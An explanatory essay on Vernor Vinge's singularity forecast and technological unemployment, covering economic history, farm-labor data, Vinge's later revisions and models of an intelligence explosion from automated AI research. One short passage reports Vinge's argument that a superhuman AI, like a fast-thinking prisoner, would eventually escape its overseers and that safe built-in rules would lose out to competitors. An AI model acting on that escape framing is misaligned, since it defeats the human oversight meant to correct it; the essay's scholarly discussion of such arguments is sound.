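# The technological singularity and technological unemployment: Vinge's prediction and the evidence

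## What technological unemployment means, and earlier predictions of it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which superhuman intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier models of the world stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, and expected the machines that would bring it about to arrive between 2005 and 2030. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, that an ever smaller elite would do the truly productive work, and that "true technological unemployment" would finally come. By writing "true", Vinge admitted that earlier predictions had failed. Writers had warned since the eighteenth century that machines would leave workers with nothing to do, but in 1993 most people who wanted a job still had one. Vinge's prediction makes sense only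 if intelligent machines break whatever pattern saved workers before.

### What counts as technological unemployment

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, defined technological unemployment as joblessness that arises when people discover ways to economize on labor faster than they find new uses for it. The definition doesn't specify how long this can continue. Keynes thought it would be temporary, while Vinge's "true" technological unemployment would last.

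When a machine takes over someone's job, the worker can face four different outcomes, which people often confuse when they argue about automation. The worker may find another job after a few months, which is temporary job loss and happens in every growing economy. The worker may search for years without finding a job, which is lasting unemployment. Some people stop searching, perhaps because they can retire early or live on a spouse's income, and economists then say that they have left the labor force, which consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Others keep working but earn less.

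The unemployment rate captures only part of technological unemployment. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers and a new machine eliminates 100 of their jobs. If all 100 people keep looking for work, the unemployment rate is 10%. If 60 of them give up, the rate is about 4%, because 40 people are searching in a labor force of 940. The town has lost the same number of jobs in both cases. A high rate can also mislead, since a recession raises unemployment even without new machines. During the Depression of the 1930s, American economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment, with some blaming labor-saving inventions and others a failure of prices to adjust.

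New machines can lower workers' pay without causing mass unemployment, an effect that is easy to miss. The handloom weavers of early industrial Britain are the standard example. Cheap machine-spun yarn helped them at first, but their wages and working conditions deteriorated once factory power looms took over weaving (MIT Stone Center, 2026). Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet cotton weavers' real wages (wages adjusted for prices) did not rise for decades, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) find no large-scale technological unemployment in the Industrial Revolution, but they also describe incomes falling for most home-based workers while factory wages rose.

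### Labor's share of income, and how easily machines replace it

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. Wages can rise while the labor share falls, as long as national income grows enough to make up for the smaller share. For example, if national income doubles while the labor share drops from 60% to 50%, total pay still rises by two thirds.

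When machines get cheaper, labor's and capital's shares of income change in a direction that depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift between inputs when relative prices change. An elasticity of 1.5 means a 1% fall in the relative price of machines raises the ratio of machines to labor by about 1.5%.

Suppose a firm spends $100 on machines for every $100 it spends on wages, and the price of machines halves while wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm uses about 1.41 times as many machines per worker (2 to the power 0.5). At half the price, those machines cost $71 per $100 of wages, so machines' share of the total falls from 50% to 41% and labor's rises to 59%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the firm uses about 2.83 times as many machines per worker. Those cost $141 per $100 of wages, so machines' share rises to 59% and labor's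 falls to 41%. With an elasticity of 1, the price and quantity effects cancel and the shares don't change.

Trucks and drivers are close to the low-elasticity case, at least while trucks need drivers, because a cheaper truck is not much use without someone to drive it. Self-driving trucks move the pair toward the high-elasticity case, so the elasticity can change as machines become able to do new tasks. Elasticity also matters for growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) examined whether cheap computing could push the economy past a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply. He called the ability of information to substitute for conventional inputs the key question.

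### Predictions from Ricardo to Nilsson

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the early nineteenth century, was at first optimistic about machines. He reasoned that if better machinery quadrupled the output of stockings per worker and demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had employed them would still exist and would be used to employ them making something else. In 1821, in a new chapter in the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he conceded that replacing labor with machinery is often "very injurious" to workers, and gave an example to show how.

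A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labor. Each year the workers produce food and necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead. They produce a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessities. The capitalist is as rich as before and still takes £2,000 in profit, so has no reason to object. But only £5,500 is left to hire labor, so demand for labor has fallen by more than half.

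The example assumes that money for machines comes straight out of a fund for wages, and Mokyr and colleagues note that Ricardo himself regarded the case as restricted. He expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more and eventually hire more. Inventions also tend to arrive gradually and absorb new savings rather than the existing wage fund. And a country that discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad. The example still shows that it is logically possible for an invention to enrich its owner and hurt workers.

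Keynes, writing in the Depression, called technological unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. People might then need to work only fifteen hours a week, and would have to learn how to use their free time. Mokyr and colleagues cite estimates that annual hours per worker in the industrialized West fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, or about 29 hours a week averaged over the whole year. Technology had greatly reduced the work needed, and workers took much of the reduction as shorter hours, but the fifteen-hour week never arrived. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* says the decline ended in the 1980s, while Mokyr and colleagues report that annual hours fell by a further 75 across the rich countries after 2000.

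Computers revived the fear of technological unemployment. In 1955, witnesses told a congressional subcommittee that automation threatened intolerable unemployment unless the country used it wisely. Chicago Booth's 1960s article *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* countered that the number of Americans with jobs had since grown from 63 million to 71 million.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, supplied a theory to go with such figures in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). The economist Joshua Gans sets out the model in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). The economy makes one good, which people either consume or save as capital. Each unit takes *a* hours of labor at wage *w*, and *b* units of capital, each costing 1 plus the interest rate *r*. Competition brings the cost of a unit down to its price, which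 Simon sets at 1:

*w* × *a* + (1 + *r*) × *b* = 1

Suppose a unit of output takes *a* = 0.58 units of labor and *b* = 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 5%. Capital then costs 0.4 × 1.05 = 0.42 per unit of output, which leaves 0.58 for labor, so the wage is 1. An invention that halves the labor needed doesn't change the cost of capital, so the wage doubles. An invention that saves only capital also raises the wage. If *b* falls to 0.3, the wage rises to about 1.18. Savers supply as much capital as anyone wants at 5%, so the gain goes to labor, the scarce input.

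Wages can fall only if the new technique needs more capital and demand for that capital raises the interest rate. Suppose labor per unit drops to 0.5 and capital rises to 0.45. At 5% interest the wage rises to about 1.06, but at 20% it falls to 0.92. So the result depends on how readily savers supply more capital. The economist Benjamin Moll commented under the Digitopoly post that he and two colleagues had shown the result can fail without the assumption of perfectly elastic capital supply. The result also assumes that every technique uses some labor, an assumption that was easy to overlook in 1965. If *a* is zero, the wage drops out of the equation, which then no longer implies that workers share in the gains.

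Simon also thought the facts supported him. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that workers had lost jobs in farming and manufacturing but had not left the labor market, and that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technical change. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. When the economist Robert Heilbroner worried that people would one day be overwhelmed by so much wealth, Simon answered that they would find ways to spend it.

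Simon held this optimistic view even though he also expected machines to be able to do any human work within about twenty years. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, links the two beliefs through the principle of comparative advantage, under which work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour of typing takes an hour away from legal work. Similarly, machines that are better than people at everything may still leave some jobs to them, provided that machine time is scarce, but the principle doesn't determine how well those jobs will pay.

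Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in the 1984 essay "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income". Nilsson accepted that AI might create a great deal of new work, but argued that AI systems could do that work too, so it would not necessarily mean more jobs for people. Nilsson welcomed this because most people would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs, and thought the real difficulty was finding a way to give people incomes without employing them. Nilsson's argument is the closest of these earlier ones to Vinge's.

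### Why mass unemployment did not follow

Many failed predictions rest on what economists call the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes leaves one fewer for people. The amount isn't fixed, for two reasons. When machines make a product cheaper, people buy more of it. In Ricardo's example, if demand for stockings had quadrupled along with output per worker, nobody would have had to leave the trade. And when people don't want more of the product, they spend what they save on other things, which also take work to make.

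Neither reason guarantees that people will do the new work. They will be needed only if there are tasks that machines can't do. According to Mokyr and colleagues, the fears of the early nineteenth century did not come true mainly because the machines of the time replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare, compute or make quick decisions. The new factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and whole new industries later needed workers of their own. Pointing out the lump-of-labor fallacy, which neither Ricardo nor Nilsson committed, therefore answers only part of the worry.

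Farming in the United States shows how this worked in a hard case, since people can eat only so much. Farms employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005). The share fell to 21.5% in 1930, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000. Output grew throughout. Total hours of farm labor fell by 83% between 1948 and 2017, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, about as thorough a displacement as in any large industry.

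Households spent a shrinking share of their income on food and more on everything else, and workers moved into the industries where spending was growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000* puts farmers and farm laborers at 33% of employment in 1910 and 1.2% in 2000. Over the same period, professional and technical workers rose from 4.4% to 23.3% and clerical workers from 5.2% to 17.4%, while total employment more than tripled. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1995), the mass movement off farms was over by the 1970s. The remaining farm employment is small but fairly steady. Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, counts 2.6 million on-farm jobs in 2022, or 1.2% of the total.

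Between 1900 and 1970 farming's share of the workforce fell by about half a percentage point a year, slowly enough for many children of farm families to start out in another trade. Families could also leave farming gradually. About 30% of farmers worked part of the year off the farm in 1930, and by 2002 about 93% of farm households had income from elsewhere. A faster decline would have left less time for these adjustments. Even in the Industrial Revolution, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with gains in productivity.

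Tractors also displaced horses and mules, which, unlike farm workers, could not move into office jobs. American farms had 21.6 million work animals in 1900 and about 3 million horses and mules in 1960. Simon had already considered the comparison with horses, and was reassured that the number of human workers does not fall with demand as the number of horses did. In his model, labor receives the gains from new technology because its supply is fixed. That is less reassuring if demand for labor disappears, because the number of workers would not fall with it.

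Two centuries of evidence show that people move to tasks that machines don't do. A farmhand could become a clerk, for example, because tractors could not keep accounts. This evidence applies to the future only if enough such tasks remain to employ everyone who needs a wage. In 2015, Mokyr and colleagues recalled how often people had wrongly announced the end of work, but still found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, because future machines might see, read and reason.

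## What Vinge argued in 1993 and later

Vinge's first published piece on the singularity was a 1983 opinion column in the magazine *Omni*, as Vinge recalls in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the version people still quote, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Technological Singularity* is a lightly edited version of the same paper, and one edit changes Vinge's prediction about work.

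The term "singularity" was older. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology that kept accelerating and seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature, and thought that without it people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The difference matters for jobs because people still do the inventing under ordinary progress, however fast it goes.

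### The argument for superhuman intelligence

Vinge didn't number his premises, but the argument comes down to five:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving at the steady pace of recent decades.
2. With such hardware, at least one of four routes will lead to superhuman intelligence within thirty years: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain.
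3. Once a greater intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, and will include the creation of still greater intelligences at shorter intervals.
4. The change will be comparable to the rise of humans among the animals, so people's old models of the world will stop working.
5. Competition will prevent anyone from stopping it.

Vinge gives evidence for the hardware trend, an analogy to support his claim that progress will speed up, and a reason why bans would fail. He mostly just asserts that good hardware will lead to superhuman intelligence and that the resulting change will be as large as he predicts.

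The evidence on hardware was respectable for its time. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 fits just inside that. But some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion, because single neurons might compute far more than most people believed. If computers double in power every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap closes in about 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 50. Even on the pessimists' estimate, then, computers would match the brain in the 2040s, provided that the doubling continues.

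Vinge explains much less about how hardware would lead to intelligence. He concedes that developing the software will probably involve many false starts, but treats them only as a reason for delay. He says there is "little doubt" that machines smarter than people would soon follow machines as smart as people. He quotes I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine good at design could design a better machine, and adds little to it.

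Vinge says three of the four routes depend on better computers, and his 2003 notes to *Technological Singularity* add that the biological route does too, indirectly. A stall in hardware would therefore hold back all four. If each route had an independent, even chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 94%, but their shared dependence on hardware makes it lower.

The routes also have very different consequences for workers, which Vinge doesn't discuss. Intelligent computers could replace people, while closer interfaces and better brains would make people more capable, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought amplification was probably the easier route because evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and he claimed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If superhuman intelligence arrives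 this way, at least the people who have been enhanced will still do the thinking.

Vinge supports his prediction that progress would speed up by comparing human thought with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the world. People can try things out in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that machines that ran such mental trials even faster would leave people as far behind as people left the animals.

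The analogy shows that the pace of invention has jumped before, but it is weaker as a forecast because some trials have to be run in the physical world. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the reaction. Vinge also saw that speed alone has limits. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He called this kind of speedup "weak superhumanity" and thought the strong kind, which he found hard to describe, was the better guide to the world after the singularity. Weak superhumanity would still be enough to displace workers, since a mind as capable as an office worker's but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds.

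Critics have often accepted that machines could become intelligent but rejected the idea of runaway self-improvement. *The Singularity* (2008), by Zorpette, Horgan and others, was a special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. One contributor, the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, expected machines to surpass people, perhaps quickly. But he argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, and that exponential growth always hits a limit because it uses up matter, energy and time exponentially. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also expected machines with human-level minds, though probably not before 2030, and thought they would arrive gradually, making the singularity "a period, not an event". Neither objection offers workers much reassurance, because machines that can do whatever people can do threaten jobs whether or not they redesign themselves, and a gradual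 arrival mainly gives people more time to adjust.

Vinge argues that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Ricardo had made much the same point about ordinary machinery. But Vinge's argument depends on governments being unable to agree on a ban and enforce it together. He says that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the result, but never explains why joint enforcement has to fail.

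Vinge also doubted that people could control the machines. He argued that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards will eventually find a way out, and that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine inferior to its less restricted competitors.

### The passage on work

Vinge gave unemployment only four sentences, in a list of symptoms that he expected people to notice as the singularity approached, before any superhuman intelligence existed. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace in perhaps eighteen months rather than decades. The automation he had in mind was the software of 1993, such as programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design.

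In the symposium paper, Vinge writes that "we are seeing" the predictions of true technological unemployment come true. The edited version has "we will see". Read literally, the original is a claim about 1993 that is hard to defend, but Vinge may have been using the present tense to describe the future, since the sentence begins "In the coming of the Singularity". The edited version is clearly a forecast, but it has no date of its own, which makes it harder to test. Vinge comments on much of the essay in his 2003 notes, but not on this passage.

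Vinge predicts that in the years before the singularity, productive work will belong to a shrinking elite. This is easy to confuse with a more drastic forecast, that nobody will need human labor after the singularity. He never states that forecast outright, but he comes close. He expects "human equivalent automation" to fill the humbler roles inside larger systems, so even work that needs no more than a human mind would go to machines. He doesn't say in the essay what those machines would cost. If they are cheap and plentiful, the end of human labor follows fairly naturally from the five premises. If machine time stays scarce, comparative advantage could still leave people some work.

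Vinge moves from the premise that tools "release us from most low-level drudgery" to the conclusion that productive work becomes the domain of a shrinking elite, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an engineering office has 10 engineers and 40 drafters, and new software takes over the drafting. If cheaper designs bring in five times as many commissions, the office will need 50 engineers. The drafters can move up into the 40 new jobs if they are able to become engineers. Otherwise, the existing engineers will earn more and the drafters will have to look for work elsewhere.

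So the prediction depends on two further premises, which Vinge doesn't argue for. One is that the remaining work takes abilities that few people have or can learn, and the other is that new work for everyone else appears too slowly. Both are claims about people and markets, and could be true even if nobody ever builds a superhuman machine.

Vinge also assumes that automation moves from lower-level jobs to higher-level ones. Yet the software he mentions could already do mathematics that most people find hard, while no machine of the time could clean a hotel room. In the *IEEE Spectrum* report, Intel cofounder Gordon Moore similarly doubted that machines would match people's physical abilities, such as the use of their fingers, even if the machines became more capable intellectually. If that gap lasted, the jobs left to people would be largely manual, and "elite" would be a poor description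 of the people doing them.

Later in the essay, Vinge discusses a different elite. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that intelligence amplification for individuals creates a "rather sinister elite". The edited version omits the reviewer and presents the remark as Vinge's own. The worry is more about violence than wages. Vinge notes that millions of years of evolution have taught people to see competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human.

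Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, credited a similar argument to a friend, Mike Gannis, who joked that he would trust only one person to become a god first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge's remedy was to encourage public research and let as many people as possible benefit from it. That would also help with wages, because if only a few people can get the amplification, productive work could become concentrated among them. The 1993 passage on work doesn't mention this cause of concentration.

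### Signs that no singularity is coming

In 1993 Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most people thought, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were right, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. Economic limits would matter as much as physical ones, because each generation of chips is more complex to design than the last and people would fail to automate the design work. The world would have superb electronics, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress.

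In his 2003 notes, Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection, which was that the hardware might arrive but nobody would be able to organize it into a superhuman mind. He offered a half-joking law, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. For example, if effectiveness equals the number of zeros in the hardware's power, going from a thousand to a million units doubles effectiveness from 3 to 6, but doubling it again to 12 takes a trillion units. Under this law, even exponentially improving hardware makes software better by only the same fixed amount each year.

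*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes how such a failure might unfold. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Fully automatic systems cause spectacular accidents. For example, a bug in automated air traffic control could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics would have allowed further progress. By 2040 in this scenario, elderly technology enthusiasts are asking why the singularity has not happened.

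Vinge's alternative to conventional programming was to learn from biology and "teach" machines, or grow them as embryos grow. Developers now train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behavior line by line, which is much closer to teaching than to the software engineering he worried about.

Vinge considered lasting unemployment a sign of success, but he didn't include employment among these signs of failure. The failed future he described still seems to involve a good deal of work. He called it bleak for programmers, but only because they would have to cope with hundreds of years of old code.

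### How Vinge revised the prediction

In 2003, Vinge called his predicted dates for the singularity reasonable, and in 2008 he repeated them, "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes". Vinge (2010), a set of notes for a talk at an AI conference, gives the same dates.

His views on speed are harder to reconcile with his prediction about jobs. In the 2003 notes he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes decades or more, from a hard takeoff, which takes a few hundred hours. In the 2005 talk he said a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors", and called it plausible and even likely. He hoped for a soft takeoff, but in a passage of the 2008 essay that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes, he imagined researchers whose experiment finally succeeds and transforms the world in "just a matter of hours".

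Rising unemployment makes sense as an early symptom of a soft takeoff, in which machines take over jobs for years before they surpass people. A hard takeoff might give no such warning, so a healthy labor market would be poor evidence against a coming singularity. Rising unemployment wouldn't be strong evidence for one either, since machines could displace many workers without ever reaching superhuman intelligence.

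"Signs of the Singularity", the 2008 essay, also used a better metaphor for automation, borrowed from the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared the boundary between human and machine tasks to a shoreline. The tasks that only people could do were once a continent. By the end of the 1900s, Vinge wrote, the rising water had turned it into an archipelago, and the question was whether any of the islands were safe. Islands can lie anywhere, so the metaphor doesn't imply, as the 1993 essay did, that automation moves from low-level jobs to high-level ones. It also leaves open how many people the remaining tasks could employ. Vinge suggested answering the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans with "Yes, but only briefly", meaning that they would soon become smarter.

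By 2010 Vinge had also argued that people could be useful after the singularity. Disasters can happen to any kind of being, he reasoned, so even superhuman machines should welcome ordinary humans as an all-purpose backup. This might give machines a reason to keep people around, but it doesn't clearly imply that people would be paid.

Vinge's fullest treatment of unemployment is in a talk at Singularity University, a California organization that teaches about fast-moving technology. *Vernor Vinge on Technological Unemployment* (Perry, 2013) includes long extracts from it. Vinge's own list dates the talk to 2012, and the host's post, *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, puts it about a month before August 1. Vinge said that technological unemployment was "a very real thing". He said academics and office workers had once been calm about the fate of buggy-whip makers, but were becoming less calm now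 that automation was reaching their own work. He had been "kind of in a tailspin" about the issue until about six weeks earlier, when preparing the talk changed his mind.

Vinge changed his view when he considered seven billion human minds connected by networks. People were still better than any machine at isolated things such as intuition and insight. He pictured vast stretches of work that algorithms could do, with "bright little spots" where a business still needed people. Managers would succeed by finding ways to do everything else "without those expensive people". He suggested that by the late 2010s the average white-collar job might consist of taking part in online groups that directed human attention to those spots. He thought this would very likely be the sustainable form of employment for fifteen or twenty years, until sometime between 2027 and 2032. His window for the singularity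 ends at about the same time, so he was describing how people might earn a living until it came.

This is a change from Vinge's 1993 position. He still considered the productive moments rare, but he no longer thought that only an elite could supply them. When someone at an earlier talk asked whether the average person had the motivation or talent to be of use, he didn't have a very good answer, but his short answer was now yes.

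The work left to people may not provide a living. Suppose people do all 1,000 steps of a project, and machines then take over 990. Each project now needs 1% as much human work, so employment stays level only if the number of projects grows a hundredfold. And if billions of people can supply the remaining insights, competition among them could push the price of an insight very low.

Perry saw at once that pay was a problem. Two of Vinge's best examples, Wikipedia and Foldit, an online game in which players help solve scientific problems, didn't pay their contributors. Sites that did pay for small tasks, such as Mechanical Turk, were nowhere near the scale or efficiency Vinge had in mind. Perry thought that paying contributors might require some sort of government mechanism. Vinge was counting on people's pleasure in the work as well as on wages. He also expected that, if things went well,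 many people would choose to consume and not take part. He thought that automation and the people who still made things would be productive enough to supply these consumers, but he didn't explain where the consumers' income would come from.

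## Whether machines that improve machines would bring a rapid transition

Vinge relied on the statistician I. J. Good for the idea that machines would design better machines, and he supported his claim that this would happen quickly mainly with an analogy to evolution. The speed matters because workers need time to change occupations. Americans took about seventy years to leave farming, but if machines as good as human researchers needed only a year or two to produce far better ones, most workers would still be in their old jobs when machines became able to do them.

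### The argument from Good to Chalmers

Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wanted this to happen, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

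The argument shows at most that the first ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs. It doesn't show that the next machine could make a comparable improvement, or make it quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

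1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the development. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much weaker than Vinge's prediction of a hard takeoff.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve a method after it first works. A better learning algorithm, for example, should produce a more intelligent machine.

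The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, the machines never get more than about 21% beyond their starting point.

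Even if the thesis is true, each 10% gain might take longer than the last. Chalmers therefore adds that the machines will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He also describes the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's argument for a "speed explosion". If computers double in speed after every two years of research, and computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, and new chips need factories that take years to build. Much recent work instead concerns software, which a company can improve and then run almost immediately on the chips it already owns.

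Chalmers finds the proportionality thesis plausible partly because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects among people. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this only shows that extra ability was very valuable at one moment, when the computer had become possible to invent. It is weak evidence on whether the tenth generation of machines would gain as much from its extra ability as the second.

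He also points out that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. It requires only that machines can use some ability, such as programming, to improve that same ability, and that other abilities improve with it. The other abilities might not improve, which matters for workers, because machines could become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at nursing.

### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

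Economists have a standard equation for research, which makes the disagreement easier to see:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it improves, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much additional effort helps. If λ is 0.8, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.74 times as fast, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, that percentage falls as the software gets better.

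Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of the software, *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β). While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it, *R* grows with *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If we choose units so that *R* equals *A*, the growth rate becomes:

*c* × *A*^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15%, since 2 to the power 0.2 is 1.15. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months, and all ten take just under six years. If β is 1.1 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 19%. Starting again with a one-year doubling, the tenth takes six and a half years, and all ten take about thirty. The software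 still becomes a thousand times better, but too slowly to call it an explosion.

With β = 0.6, the doubling times shrink so quickly that *A* reaches infinity after about 7.7 years, which is a defect of the equation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and note that it must break down eventually, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

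### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks a claim this dramatic needs strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom provides it.

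One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is above zero.

But an explosion can happen even if β is above zero, as long as it is smaller than λ. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled only about four times. When both grow steadily, the ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of chip density divided by that of research effort, which is about five. If AI software behaved like this, progress would accelerate once AI did the research, even though ideas kept getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom and colleagues measured research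 by spending, which pays for equipment as well as labor, so extra labor alone would achieve less.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. Vinge's half-joking law about software described the same pattern. How much this shows depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had conceded that his argument would fail on some scales of intelligence. The self-improvement loop depends on how much an improvement adds to research, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has a satisfactory way of measuring that.

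Bottlenecks seem to me a more serious problem than chess ratings.

If AI did 95% of the work of research instantly, but people still needed as long as before for the other 5%, research would go at most twenty times faster. Long training runs could also limit the pace, since some now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues reply that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and that automation might spread quickly enough that no human bottleneck slows research for long. They concede that there are no good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

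### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The ratio is 1.33 in the example with β = 0.6 and 0.73 in the one with β = 1.1.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate what happens after AI fully automates AI research to estimate how large an explosion would be. Their model needs an initial speedup, a value for *r* and a distance to the limits of what software can do. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, centered on 1.2. They estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. The ranges are largely judgment, so these percentages reflect what the two researchers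 find plausible more than anything they measured.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) instead estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would die out.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

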